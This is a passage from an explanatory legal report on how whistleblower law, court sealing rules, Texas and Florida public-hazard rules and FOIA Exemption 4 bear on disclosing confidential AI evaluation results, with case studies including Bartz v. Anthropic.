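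These protections do not cover METR's staff, who work for METR and not for the developer. According to the California Legislature's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. This omission is unfortunate for embedded assessments. Illinois's AI law has similar protections for employees. New York's AI law has none, although the state's general whistleblower law covers employees and some independent contractors.

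The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from trade secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection also covers people who don't work for the company that owns the secret. A METR researcher who found evidence that a developer had lied in a transparency report could therefore give it in confidence to California's attorney general without being liable for disclosing a trade secret.

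The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and developing AI dangerously fast may be legal. It covers trade secret claims but does not expressly cover a claim for breach of an NDA, though a court might refuse to enforce an NDA against somebody who reported a crime. It covers disclosures to American officials, so it would not clearly protect a researcher who sent the unredacted November assessment to the UK committee.

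European law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU's trade secrets directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Its whistleblower directive now covers violations of the AI Act, and it protects many contractors too. The whistleblower directive can also protect a disclosure to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. The disclosure must still concern a breach of the law, so neither directive creates a general right to publish alarming evaluation results.

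The American immunity also covers disclosing a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed in a lawsuit, if the person files it under seal. A judge may then have to decide whether the secret should stay sealed.

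## How US courts decide whether to seal a record

A US judge who is asked to seal a document is supposed to presume that the public may read it. The party that wants secrecy must justify it, and the judge must explain in writing why it is necessary. In practice, federal judges grant at least nine in ten sealing requests, mostly without the explanation that the law requires. An AI company that redacts an evaluator's report under an NDA usually doesn't have to justify the redactions to anyone else.

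### Filed and unfiled documents

US courts presume that a court record is open unless somebody justifies closing it. This presumption of access comes from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The Supreme Court confirmed it in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), which lawyers on both sides of sealing disputes have cited ever since. Broadcasters and a record company wanted to copy White House tapes that a jury had heard at the trial of President Nixon's former aides. The Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy court records, but refused the request, mainly because Congress had created another procedure for releasing the tapes. It also noted that judges may stop people from using court files to pursue private grudges or to obtain business information that would harm a litigant's competitive position.

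Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, a study of sealing in the federal courts, explain that open records let citizens check how judges and litigants behave, show other people what the law requires in practice, and reveal dangers such as defective products. But the legal scholar Arthur Miller has argued that courts exist to settle private disputes, not to generate information for the public. On that view, sealing a document does little harm when both sides want it secret. Appeals courts have mostly disagreed, and tell trial judges to protect the public's interest even when nobody in the courtroom objects to sealing.

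Much of the information exchanged in a lawsuit never becomes a court record. Before a trial, each side must usually hand over relevant documents and answer the other's questions, a process called discovery. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation, and a trial court ordered the group to give them the names of donors and members. The court also barred the newspapers from publishing what they learned through discovery. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, reasoning that pretrial questioning had not been open to the public at common law and that the newspapers had obtained the information only through the court's procedure. They could still publish the same facts if they found them elsewhere.

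The ban in *Seattle Times* was a protective order, which limits who may see or use information the parties exchange. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue one for "good cause", for example to spare a party embarrassment or undue expense. Lawyers often agree on the terms themselves, partly because they hand over documents more readily when they know the other side can't publish them.

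But once a party files one of those documents with the court, it usually becomes a judicial record, and the protective order is no longer enough to keep it secret. This makes sense because discovery produces a lot of irrelevant material, whereas a party files a document to persuade the judge of something. If the judge relies on it, people need to see it to understand the decision.

### From the request to the ruling

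The public has a right of access only to judicial records, which one federal appeals court defines as documents filed to influence a judge's decision. The public therefore has no right to see a company's internal report, however alarming, if the other side receives it in discovery and never files it.

The judge then has to choose between two standards. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes California, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal most records but only "good cause" to seal papers that have little to do with the merits, meaning who should win and why. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), a police detective sued the city, claiming it had retaliated against him for reporting misconduct by other officers, and a newspaper asked to see the sealed documents. The court held that a party needed compelling reasons, backed by specific facts,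 to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case, and that an earlier protective order covering the same documents was not enough.

For years, many judges in the Ninth Circuit applied the stricter standard only to motions that could end a lawsuit. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), car owners had asked for an early order requiring Chrysler to warn drivers about an alleged defect. The trial judge applied the "good cause" standard to the supporting documents because the request could not end the case. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the stricter standard applies to any motion that is "more than tangentially related to the merits", whether or not it could end the case. A request to warn drivers about a defect is closely related to whether the defect exists.

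Most other circuits require a compelling interest or recognise a strong presumption of access, while the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, accepts something close to "good cause" for at least some records. Judges also disagree about whether the right of access to civil records comes from the First Amendment or only from the common law. The source matters because Congress can override a common-law right with an ordinary statute.

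The party that wants a record sealed has to meet whichever standard applies. This is true even if the other side agrees to the sealing, because the two sides cannot waive the public's right of access. An outsider, such as a newspaper, may join the case solely to ask the judge to unseal a record, and the party defending the secrecy still has to justify it.

The party seeking to seal a record must identify a serious injury and show with specific facts that publication would cause it. A general statement that the material is confidential is not enough. According to *Kamakana*, it is also not enough that publication might embarrass somebody, incriminate them or expose them to more lawsuits. A company has a much better case if it fears that a rival will copy its product.

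The judge weighs the harm disclosure would cause against the public's interest in the document. That interest is strongest in documents that help decide the case, such as the evidence for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. It is weaker for filings in a discovery dispute. It is also stronger when the government is a party, when the case is a class action that will bind people who are not in court, or when the subject is public health. Some states have special rules for records about public dangers.

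Even a party with a good reason for secrecy may hide only what that reason requires, a principle called narrow tailoring. If redacting two lines would protect a secret, the judge should not seal the whole document. Secrecy should also end when the reason for it does, and one appeals court has said that a judge must then lift the seal at the earliest possible moment.

Finally, the judge has to give reasons. In *Shane Group v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (2016), buyers of hospital care accused an insurer of driving up prices. The trial court sealed the request to treat the case as a class action, along with all 90 attachments. The appeals court called the arguments for sealing them "brief, perfunctory, and patently inadequate". The two sides then settled, and class members who wanted to object could not read the evidence about what their claims were worth. The Sixth Circuit threw out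 both the sealing orders and the approval of the settlement. It held that a judge must explain why the interest in secrecy is compelling, why the interest in access is weaker, and why the seal is no broader than necessary. An appeals court can cancel a sealing order solely because the judge failed to give this explanation.

California's state courts have a compact version of the test. Under Rule 2.550(d) of the California Rules of Court, a judge may seal a record only after expressly finding facts that establish all five of these points:

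1. An overriding interest overcomes the public's right of access to the record.
2. That interest supports sealing the record.
3. There is a substantial probability that the interest will suffer if the record stays open.
4. The proposed sealing is narrowly tailored.
5. No less restrictive means would protect the interest.

The third point is the easiest to overlook. A company may have a valid interest in protecting its designs, but it must still show that publishing the particular record would probably damage that interest. The rule does not apply to discovery motions, so California's state courts draw much the same line as the Ninth Circuit.

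### Why the words "trade secret" are not enough

Trade secrets are among the interests courts protect most readily. Judges may also protect business information that isn't legally a trade secret, such as contract prices, if competitors could use it. A party seeking to seal a passage must show that it contains such information and that the information is not already public. The judge then considers how much the passage matters to the case, so a party with a real commercial interest in secrecy can still lose.

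A dispute in Texas shows how this works for long technical documents. Philips sued Image Technology Consulting for allegedly bypassing the security on Philips' MRI scanners. The parties wanted to seal whole expert reports and transcripts of testimony, hundreds of pages in all. Expert reports resemble AI evaluators' reports because they set out an outside specialist's methods, evidence and conclusions, and often draw on a company's confidential documents.

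Judge Jane Boyle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to seal entire expert reports in her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* of March 2025. She had earlier let the parties seal one of the reports, but changed her mind after reading the reports alongside the arguments they supported. Philips had said the reports contained trade secrets, but they also contained the experts' credentials, which were not secret, and facts that Philips had already put in public court papers. Boyle gave the parties eight days to file public versions and justify every redaction. If they failed, the court would unseal the reports.

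One exhibit listed many of Philips' trade secrets, but only by name. Boyle ordered Philips to publish it, because a competitor could not recreate any of the secrets from their names. Philips also wanted records of an internal investigation sealed. Boyle read them, found nothing that would help a competitor, and ordered Philips to publish them too.

The defendants' customer invoices, by contrast, could stay sealed in full. They amounted to a customer list with prices, and publishing them would have put the defendants at a disadvantage in later negotiations. The exact sums also had no bearing on who should win. Boyle also accepted the redactions in Philips' own briefs. Philips had prepared a public version of each brief with only the sensitive parts removed, which it had not done for the expert reports.

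Philips's more worrying argument was that describing how the defendants had got past its security would help other people do the same. Boyle was willing to assume this but still refused to seal the description, because the defendants' conduct was the basis of the lawsuit. Philips had weakened its position months earlier by describing much of the method in a public brief, including a certificate that impersonated one of its engineers. Without that disclosure, the ruling would be harder to defend, because publishing a working method of attack on hospital equipment could hurt people outside the case, and a judge can usually explain a decision without printing every step.

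### Anthropic's redactions in Bartz

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying books to train its models. Anthropic relied on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. To argue over that defence, both sides filed documents showing how much text Anthropic had used, where the text came from and what books were worth to the company. Both sides tried to seal far too much. A judge refused every request then pending, but agreed to give them a second chance to redact only what was essential.

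In *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the shorter list passage by passage. The court's local rules required the parties to state, for each passage, what interest justified the redaction, what injury publication would cause, and why a smaller redaction would not be enough.

| What Anthropic wanted to hide | Ruling | Main reason |
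|---|---|---|
| The total amount of text used for training | Refused | It mattered to the fair use argument and was out of date |
| Old computing costs and numbers of users | Refused | They showed the scale of Anthropic's budget and of the public benefit, and were out of date |
| Detailed breakdowns of the training text | Mostly allowed | They revealed more to competitors and mattered less to the case |
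| How many books Anthropic planned to scan | Often split: digits hidden, units visible | Readers needed the rough scale but not the exact figure |
| What Anthropic might spend on books in future | Allowed | The figure looked forward, so it was less likely to be out of date |
| An employee's remark that books are better than web content | Refused | It was critical to the case, and publishing it would do Anthropic little or no harm |
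| Results of an experiment on training with books | Split: some graphs hidden, the text beside them visible | The general points had little commercial value |

The age of the documents counted heavily against Anthropic. One memo was more than two years old and dated from when the company's data team had four people. Martínez-Olguín observed that the AI industry boasts of moving at "warp speed", and unsealed several passages that described the company's strategy in broad terms. The breakdowns of training text were probably out of date too, but most of them stayed sealed because readers could follow the argument without them.

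Judge Martínez-Olguín often unsealed only part of a passage. Hiding the digits of a figure but leaving the word "million" visible shows readers the scale without giving competitors the number. In one chart of the text used to train the first Claude model, she unsealed a column of percentages and the labels "Books" and "Academic", and let Anthropic hide the rest. Competitors could have used the full breakdown, but the authors' case depended on how much books had contributed.

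Martínez-Olguín was skeptical of redactions that seemed to protect Anthropic's legal position. The judge thought some of the redactions in a long internal document about removing duplicate texts from Anthropic's training data would hide little except "points of embarrassment or points of weakness" in the company's arguments. The judge also doubted that redacting a declaration by one of Anthropic's experts would keep anything from competitors, and thought it would confuse only ordinary readers. An employee swore that another document was sensitive, but had once written that there might be nothing "actionable" in it. The judge said the sworn statement "counts for little".

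The judge also did not search the documents for secrets that Anthropic had failed to point out. When the company redacted too much, the judge sometimes refused to seal any of the passage, even parts that might have deserved protection. This is harsh, but it gives companies a strong reason to redact only what matters.

The order was more lenient in places. Martínez-Olguín kept some pages of the document on duplicates secret even though their redactions were a little too broad, because the pages mattered less to the public and more to competitors. She granted all the remaining requests from discovery disputes, mostly because they had little to do with the merits. She explained most of her rulings carefully, but she kept more than a dozen passages hidden "for the reasons stated in the motion", so anyone who wants to know those reasons has to find the motion.

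### Two million cases

Few sealing orders are as thorough as these two. Engstrom and colleagues, mainly at Stanford and Berkeley, studied whether trial judges follow the strict rules that appeals courts have set. They used records of more than two million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011 and followed each case for up to three years.

Every case has a docket, a public log of what the parties file and what the judge orders. The researchers searched the dockets for entries containing words that begin with "seal". They labelled a random sample of 2,500 entries by hand, recording whether each was a request to seal, an objection or a ruling, and whether the judge had granted the request. They used these examples to train and test software, including large language models, that labelled the rest. They also read more than 600 sealing orders themselves to find out how judges explained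 their decisions.

About 3% of the cases had at least one sealed document, but the share was about 10% among cases that reached summary judgment, where the public has the most reason to look. The other side openly opposed about 7% of sealing requests and expressly agreed to 18%, while the docket showed no response to roughly three-quarters.

By the software's count, judges refused about 11% of requests to seal. The researchers think this is an overestimate, because the software sometimes mistook other kinds of ruling for sealing orders, and judges probably refuse other kinds of request more often. The refusal rate was far lower in the orders the researchers read.

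| Sealing orders that the researchers read | Share |
|---|---|
| Granted the request in full | 96% |
| Refused it in full | 2.4% |
| Cited any legal standard | Just under half |
| Tried to apply the law to the facts | 10% |
| Contained a specific finding of fact | 3% |
| Copied a party's draft order with little or no change | About 40% |
| Sealed entire filings | More than half |

When judges cited a standard, they most often cited "good cause", which is usually the wrong one. It can be correct in the Eleventh Circuit and in discovery disputes, but even with those orders excluded, 32% of the remaining orders at summary judgment relied on it. Fewer than 1% of the orders refused a sealing request because a redaction or another narrower measure would have been enough.

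Judges were no stricter in cases where the law requires them to be. They refused 1.6% of requests connected with summary judgment, less than the average. They granted 98% of requests in tort cases, which include claims about dangerous products, compared with 95% in other cases. Among judges who ruled on at least ten requests, between 12% and 15% never refused one (the draft study gives both figures).

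Lawyers who know that a judge will read their requests closely might file only strong ones, so a high success rate does not prove that judges are careless. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and base their argument on the text of the orders. A judge who writes a short order might also be adopting good reasons from the request, so they looked at 40 requests behind some of the barest orders. Just over half cited a legal standard, but almost always only by mentioning a local rule in passing.

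This is strong evidence that judges often fail to explain why they seal records, but weaker evidence that they seal the wrong things, because the researchers could not read the sealed passages to judge which ones deserved protection. Some unexplained orders no doubt covered medical records or real trade secrets. The cases are also old, though Engstrom and colleagues know of no drastic change since. They cite law professor Elizabeth Rowe's research on cases from 2019 to 2023, which found that requests to seal were common and that opposing parties rarely contested them.

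### Three causes

Engstrom and colleagues blame local rules, lawyers and judges. Most federal trial courts have their own rules on sealing, and some contradict the appeals court above them. For example, the Seventh Circuit requires a compelling interest in secrecy, but the local rule in Chicago lets a judge seal a record "for good cause shown". In Nebraska, a party does not have to ask for a seal if a protective order already covers the document.

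Lawyers have little reason to object to sealing. By the time a document reaches the court, both sides may have treated it as confidential for months under a protective order. Many plaintiffs' lawyers earn a share of whatever the client wins, so they usually earn nothing extra for time spent opposing a seal. The client may want a quick settlement, and a fight over secrecy could antagonise the company that would have to pay it. The researchers call the result "shadow consent" because nobody resists the secrecy, despite never having agreed to it.

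That leaves judges, who have many cases and are used to hearing both sides. When only one side speaks, it is easy for them to sign the draft order. Some may also share Miller's view that their job is to settle disputes, which secrecy can help them do. Appeals courts seldom correct them, because a party that did not oppose a seal will not appeal it. Outsiders could step in, but Rowe found that they did so in fewer than 0.3% of cases with a request to seal.

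The lack of opposition is probably the most important of these causes. Confusing local rules cannot explain why so few orders contain findings of fact, since a judge applying the "good cause" standard should make them too. An opponent would at least force the judge to choose between two arguments and would have a reason to appeal.

### Proposed reforms

The researchers' main proposal is a national rule on sealing. *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (Engstrom, 2026), sent in July to the committee that drafts federal court rules, contains the text of a new Rule 5.3. The rule would allow sealing only when a compelling interest outweighs the presumption of public access, and would forbid judges to seal a whole document if a redaction would do. A party requesting a seal would have to identify each passage to be sealed, the interest at stake, the injury disclosure would cause,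 and why nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would have to explain the decision in the order and state whether the seal expires on a particular date. Anyone could oppose a request or later ask the court to unseal a record. Neither the parties' agreement nor a protective order would be enough to justify a seal.

The committee had dropped the subject only months earlier. As Engstrom recounts, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) mentioned a view that it was "unnecessary" to tell judges that sealing requires more than a protective order does. The study is good evidence against that view, since judges cited the wrong standard so often. Two supporters wrote to the committee in August: the legal non-profit Public Justice, in *Support for Professor Freeman Engstrom's Suggestion for a New Federal Rule* (2026), and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh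 (2026), who had proposed a sealing rule in 2020. Even if the committee agrees, a new federal rule usually takes about three years to come into force.

A rule alone would not be enough. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that judges granted 96% of joint requests for protective orders, usually without the finding of good cause that Rule 26(c) requires. In *Bartz*, the local rule already required nearly everything from a party that Rule 5.3 would require, and both sides still asked to redact far too much. They narrowed their redactions after a judge refused all of them.

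The second proposal would address the lack of opposition by giving people a financial reason to challenge sealing. In class actions, outsiders who successfully challenge a bad settlement can sometimes recover their lawyers' fees, and Engstrom and colleagues suggest something similar for people who get a record unsealed. Such a rule would be hard to design. A class settlement usually creates a fund that can pay the fees, but a sealing dispute does not, so Congress or the courts would have to decide who pays. If any disclosure earned a fee, some lawyers would seek to unseal harmless records because those cases were easy to win.

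The researchers also want better training for judges and closer supervision by appeals courts, which could check samples of sealing orders and give trial judges a list of questions to answer. Training would cost little and might clear up the confusion over standards, but it would not give judges more time. Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026), a policy brief on the study, accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much secrecy is best, but criticizes trial judges for not applying the test that appeals courts have already chosen.

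## Court rules on secrets that concern a danger to the public

The ordinary sealing test applies only to documents filed in court. When such documents concern a dangerous product, federal judges give little weight to the company's fear for its reputation. Rules in Texas and Florida can also open documents that nobody has filed. But Florida's law covers only things that have already injured someone, so it would not cover most of the dangers that AI evaluators look for.

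### Cigarette tests and a baby carrier

In *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1983), the tobacco company fought the agency over whether the agency's tests accurately measured the tar and nicotine in Barclay cigarettes. The trial judge sealed documents in the case, but the Sixth Circuit lifted the seal. Judge Merritt's opinion held that trade secrets can justify sealing but harm to a company's reputation cannot, and noted that smokers had an interest in accurate figures. He added that the more a company wants to hide something, the more the public needs to know it. That goes too far, because companies also closely guard harmless recipes.

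A company can lose as much money when customers stop buying a product they have learned is dangerous as when a rival copies its formula. But customers who avoid a dangerous product are using the information for the purpose that justifies publishing it. A rival who copies a formula takes the benefit of the company's research without making the public safer.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, drew the same distinction in *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), a case that had been conducted entirely in secret. A 2008 law requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to keep a public online database of reports that products have harmed people. Manufacturers see each report first and can object that it is materially inaccurate. According to Judge Floyd's opinion, a local government agency submitted a report that blamed an infant's death on one company's product. The company rejected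 several corrected versions from the Commission, sued to stop publication, and asked to keep the case under seal and to appear only as "Company Doe".

Under the trial court's local rules, the case stayed sealed until the judge ruled on that request. Judge Alexander Williams took nine months to rule on it, waiting until he decided the whole case. He found the report materially inaccurate and barred the Commission from publishing it.

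Williams gave three reasons for continued secrecy. The company's "reputational and fiscal health" outweighed the public's "abstract interest" in the lawsuit, publicity would undo the order the company had just won, and a company should not have to risk the harm it was asking a court to prevent. Williams then let the company propose redactions to the court's opinion and adopted them over the Commission's objection that they were too broad. The redacted opinion ran to 73 pages, according to Public Citizen's *Federal appeals court orders records in the “Company Doe” case unsealed*. In one passage, readers could learn only that the report had failed to connect one redacted item to another.

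Public Citizen and two other consumer groups appealed, and the Fourth Circuit ordered the trial court to unseal everything. Floyd wrote that companies often face embarrassing claims in court, and that a company's wish to protect its image does not outweigh the public's right of access. But a strong interest in trade secrets may justify sealing part of a record. The company had won the right to keep the report out of the database, but this did not give it a right to keep the lawsuit secret.

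This is hard on a company that had just persuaded a judge that the accusation was unreliable. But people who read the unsealed file would also see why the judge rejected the accusation, which they could not have learned from the database entry alone.

The third judge, Hamilton, agreed with the result only because the company had offered no proof of harm. Hamilton would have decided the other way if experts had shown that publicity was highly likely to cause substantial and irreparable economic damage. Under the majority's reasoning, even this might not have been enough, but the majority also relied partly on the lack of evidence. The decision therefore leaves some doubt about whether a company could win if it proved that publicity would badly damage its reputation.

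The court also criticised the nine-month delay, because the public is entitled to follow a case as it happens. It held that the right of access also covers the docket, since nobody can challenge the sealing of a document they do not know exists. It let the consumer groups appeal even though the Commission had abandoned its own appeal. The trial court unsealed the record in June 2014, nearly two years after deciding the case, and named the company as The Ergo Baby Carrier Inc., according to Public Citizen.

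None of this depended on whether the product had really hurt anyone, so a filed document that warned of a future danger would be open on the same terms. But the public learned about this dispute only because the company sued to stop a government agency from publishing something, and a company that faces no such publication can keep a warning in its own files.

### Two state rules from 1990

In 1990, Texas and Florida each adopted measures meant to cover some documents that are never filed in court. Texas's measure was a court rule, Rule 76a, whose text appears in *Side-by-Side Comparison of Rule 76a* (2022). Florida passed the Sunshine in Litigation Act, now in the Florida Statutes as *Sunshine in litigation; concealment of public hazards prohibited* (2015).

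| | Texas Rule 76a | Florida's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Matters with a "probable adverse effect" on general public health or safety | A "public hazard", which "has caused and is likely to cause injury" |
| Unfiled documents from discovery | Presumed open if they concern such a matter | A judge may not order secrecy that conceals a hazard |
| Private agreements | Unfiled settlements that restrict information about such a matter are presumed open, except for the sums of money | Any part of a contract that conceals a hazard is void |
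| Trade secrets | An interest for the judge to weigh, with an exception for some lawsuits | Protected if they are not pertinent to a hazard |
| Who may object to secrecy | Anyone | Anyone substantially affected, including the news media |

To seal a court record in Texas, a party must show "a specific, serious and substantial interest which clearly outweighs" both the presumption of openness and any probable harm that sealing would do to public health or safety. It must also show that no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. The party must post a public notice, and anyone may take part in the hearing. Judges may not seal their own orders and opinions, so a Texas judge could not have issued the blacked-out opinion in *Company Doe*.

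The Texas exception for trade secrets covers unfiled discovery only in cases "originally initiated to preserve bona fide trade secrets" or similar property. The rule can apply to a tyre maker's secret test data in unfiled discovery when an injured driver sues the company, but not when the company sues a former engineer for taking the same data, however dangerous the tyres are. The exception is sensible in most business disputes, but it also helps a company that sues someone for trying to expose a danger.

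A 2013 Texas statute made trade secret lawsuits even more private. In *HouseCanary, Inc. v. Title Source, Inc.*, a property valuation company accused a customer of misusing its trade secrets, then sought to seal trial exhibits. Justice Busby held that the statute creates a presumption in favour of protecting alleged trade secrets in such cases. A company that wants to seal records therefore no longer has to show that secrecy outweighs openness or the effect on public health or safety. It still has to give public notice, so outsiders can at least find out that it wants to keep something secret.

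### A Texas tyre case

The Texas Supreme Court made Rule 76a harder to use in *General Tire, Inc. v. Kepple* (1998). Kyle Kepple was severely injured when a Ford Bronco rolled over, and his father claimed the tread had separated from a defective tyre. During the lawsuit, General Tire handed over design specifications, test data and records of tyres customers had returned under warranty. After the case settled, the family's lawyers asked to make the documents public, and the lower courts agreed.

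The Supreme Court reversed those decisions and restored the order that kept the documents confidential. Hecht wrote that opening a company's design and testing records requires evidence of both a defect and "some nexus between the alleged defect and the documents at issue". The family's expert had found the defect by examining tyres from accidents, but could not link it to anything in the documents.

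This requirement keeps records secret if the public would learn nothing about the danger from them. But Hecht also held that outsiders may not read the documents before the judge decides whether the rule covers them, so outsiders can hardly show the connection. They need help from someone in the lawsuit who has read the documents, and that person may already have settled.

The warranty records show that competitive and reputational harm can overlap. The family's expert called such data the tyre industry's "report card" and thought General's revealed an extraordinary number of tread separations. General's expert blamed a computer error, and the corrected rate was 0.8%, well under the 1.5% that the family's expert considered acceptable. General also argued that the records were trade secrets, and its witness testified that a competitor could use them to persuade dealers to switch brands, as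 the Texas Supreme Court recounts. That would be a competitive loss, but it would happen because dealers thought less of General's tyres. A judge who accepts this argument too readily will protect a company's reputation as if it were a trade secret.

Under the restored order, lawyers in other lawsuits over General's tyres could still see the documents. This helped people who had already been in an accident, but not drivers who still had the tyres on their cars.

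Hecht had opposed this part of the rule from the beginning. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement by Justice Gonzalez and Justice Hecht*, Gonzalez and Hecht (1990) accepted that papers a party chooses to file should normally be open, but thought it quite different to force people to give private information to an opponent and then publish it. They also warned that a sealing order could never be final, because anyone who had not known about the hearing could ask for another. Their privacy argument is strong for medical records but weaker for test data on a product sold to the public.

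As worded, Rule 76a can cover a risk that has not yet injured anyone, because a danger can have a "probable adverse effect" before the first accident. That effect would be difficult to prove without any accidents. An internal test that predicted failures would probably be the best candidate, because the document would itself be evidence of the danger and the link that Hecht required would be obvious.

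In 2022, the Texas Supreme Court's advisory committee considered a draft that would have reversed Rule 76a for trade secrets and for anything covered by a confidentiality agreement, including an NDA signed with an outsider before the lawsuit. Judges would have presumed that such information could be sealed unless an objector, usually without having read it, showed that secrecy would probably harm public health or safety. A law professor at Texas Tech University (2022) urged the court to reject this presumption, partly because it conflicted with the federal presumption of access. The Texas Supreme Court (2026) lists no amendment to Rule 76a among its 2026 orders up to 6 November.

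### Florida's "public hazard"

If a company asks a Florida court to keep documents secret and shows good cause, the judge must inspect them in private. The judge must then allow disclosure of anything that concerns a public hazard or could help people protect themselves from one, even if it is a trade secret. The judge does not weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the danger, but may allow disclosure of only the portion that is necessary or useful to the public.

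Critics say this gives trade secrets no real protection. According to the Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011), one scholar objected that the Act protects only secrets unrelated to a hazard, and that it would not have applied to those secrets anyway. Others argued that forcing a company to reveal a trade secret takes its property without compensation. But the limit on what a judge may disclose gives companies some protection. A tyre maker might have to reveal tests in which the tread came off, but probably not the recipe for its rubber, unless drivers needed it to protect themselves.

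Florida's courts worked out much of the procedure in two cases against Goodyear. In the first, a tyre exploded and injured Ronnie Jones. The trial judge thought it too early to decide whether the tyres were a public hazard, and in 2000 made all the disputed documents confidential until after the trial. After Jones won, Goodyear argued that the documents were trade secrets and that some concerned other tyres. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Jones* (2005), Judge Rothenberg held that Goodyear had lost its right to a hearing on those points by asking for the blanket order and benefiting from it for five years.

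Goodyear also argued that the Act served no purpose after a verdict, because the public already knew about the hazard. Rothenberg answered that the documents might still contain information people could use to protect themselves, and upheld the Act as constitutional.

In the second case, over a motor home accident, Goodyear itself wanted the judge to inspect the documents first. The trial judge expected a mass of technical records that would be impossible to understand, and preferred to let the parties mark documents as confidential and bring only their disagreements to court. In *Goodyear v. Schalmo* (2008), Judge Villanti called this approach logical but held that the Act does not allow it. A judge must look at the disputed documents before making them confidential, however technical they are. This review takes time, but the delay in Jones's case shows why it is worth doing early.

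Plaintiffs can misuse the Act too. A woman whose son had died in a Ford Explorer persuaded a trial judge to declare eleven model years of the car a public hazard, although Ford was not asking that court to keep anything secret. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Hall-Edwards* (2009), Judge Salter cancelled the declaration, holding that the Act applies only where a court has ordered confidentiality or a party is asking for it, and that Ford should have had a proper chance to present evidence. The declaration was also too broad, because the accident involved only one model year.

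The Florida Senate notes that a federal court ruled in 1992 that the Act does not apply in federal cases. Salter held that it could not override a federal confidentiality order. State courts have also limited it to physical dangers, so it does not cover financial fraud.

The definition of a public hazard has attracted the most criticism. Lawyers who defend companies complain that it could cover almost anything. Faegre Drinker's *Protecting Confidential Information Under the Florida Sunshine in Litigation Act* gives bicycles and high-heeled shoes as examples, since both have injured people and will do so again. Yet a hazard must both have caused injury and be likely to cause more. The definition therefore leaves out a product that is likely to injure people but has not done so yet, even if the manufacturer knows about the danger and the public does not. Salter's objection to grouping different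 models together suggests that a company could also treat each new version of a product as having no record of injuries.

The Act voids parts of private contracts as well as court orders, so in principle it could free an evaluator from an NDA that concealed a public hazard, but only after the AI system had injured somebody.

### How often people use these rules

Lawyers told the Florida Senate's researchers in 2011 that they did not often invoke the Act. They used it mostly in product liability cases, especially against the car industry, and rarely to challenge private settlements. The media had asked for disclosure in only a few cases. This evidence comes from conversations, and nobody seems to have counted cases in either state. Low use might mean that companies have stopped asking for secrecy they expect to lose. It could equally mean that nobody objects when they ask, as is usual when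 parties ask federal judges to seal records.

The Florida Senate reported that more than 30 states considered similar proposals around 1990, but besides the Texas rule, it listed new laws only in Florida, Virginia, Arkansas and Washington. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced federal versions from 1990 on, but none had become law by 2011.

### The objection about settlements

Opponents of these rules argue that companies will settle fewer cases if they cannot pay plaintiffs to stay silent. Settlements save the courts time and let the two sides agree on terms that suit them. Opponents also fear that plaintiffs will demand trade secrets and then threaten to publish them to extract more money.

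The counterargument is that the injured person is paid to keep quiet while future customers, who had no part in the agreement, remain at risk of injury. The Florida Senate found general agreement that settlements are useful but no agreement on whether they require confidentiality, and it cited no figures for either side.

A company would still have good reasons to settle without a promise of silence, since a trial would be expensive and would usually make more of the evidence public. But the injured person might receive less, because silence is worth money to the company. Texas reduces this problem by letting the parties keep the settlement amount secret, so the company doesn't have to show the next claimant how much it paid.

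## Other rules for confidential safety data: government records, pesticides and audit inspections

Legislators can settle some disputes over secrecy themselves instead of leaving them to judges. They can decide in advance which kinds of information are public, as Congress did for pesticide safety studies, or set a deadline after which secrecy ends, as it did for criticisms of accounting firms. Freedom of information laws still require case-by-case decisions, but officials make most of them. These laws matter more for AI now that British and American officials hold the results of tests on unreleased models.

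### Company information in US government files

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from outside the government. From 1974 to 2019, most courts allowed this only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied the information or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

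The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through food stamps. The newspaper won in the trial court and the department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The Supreme Court sided with the grocers and ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private, has actually done so, and received an assurance of privacy from the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

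An AI developer that gives government testers unpublished details of its training would easily meet this standard. The exemption contains no public interest test, so it makes no difference how dangerous the model is. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the ruling could make some companies more willing to share information with the government. METR accepted broad redaction rights for much the same reason.

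Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record under this exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York took this to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The government may therefore have to explain how disclosure would hurt the company, but neither the agency nor the court weighs that harm against the public's need for the information.

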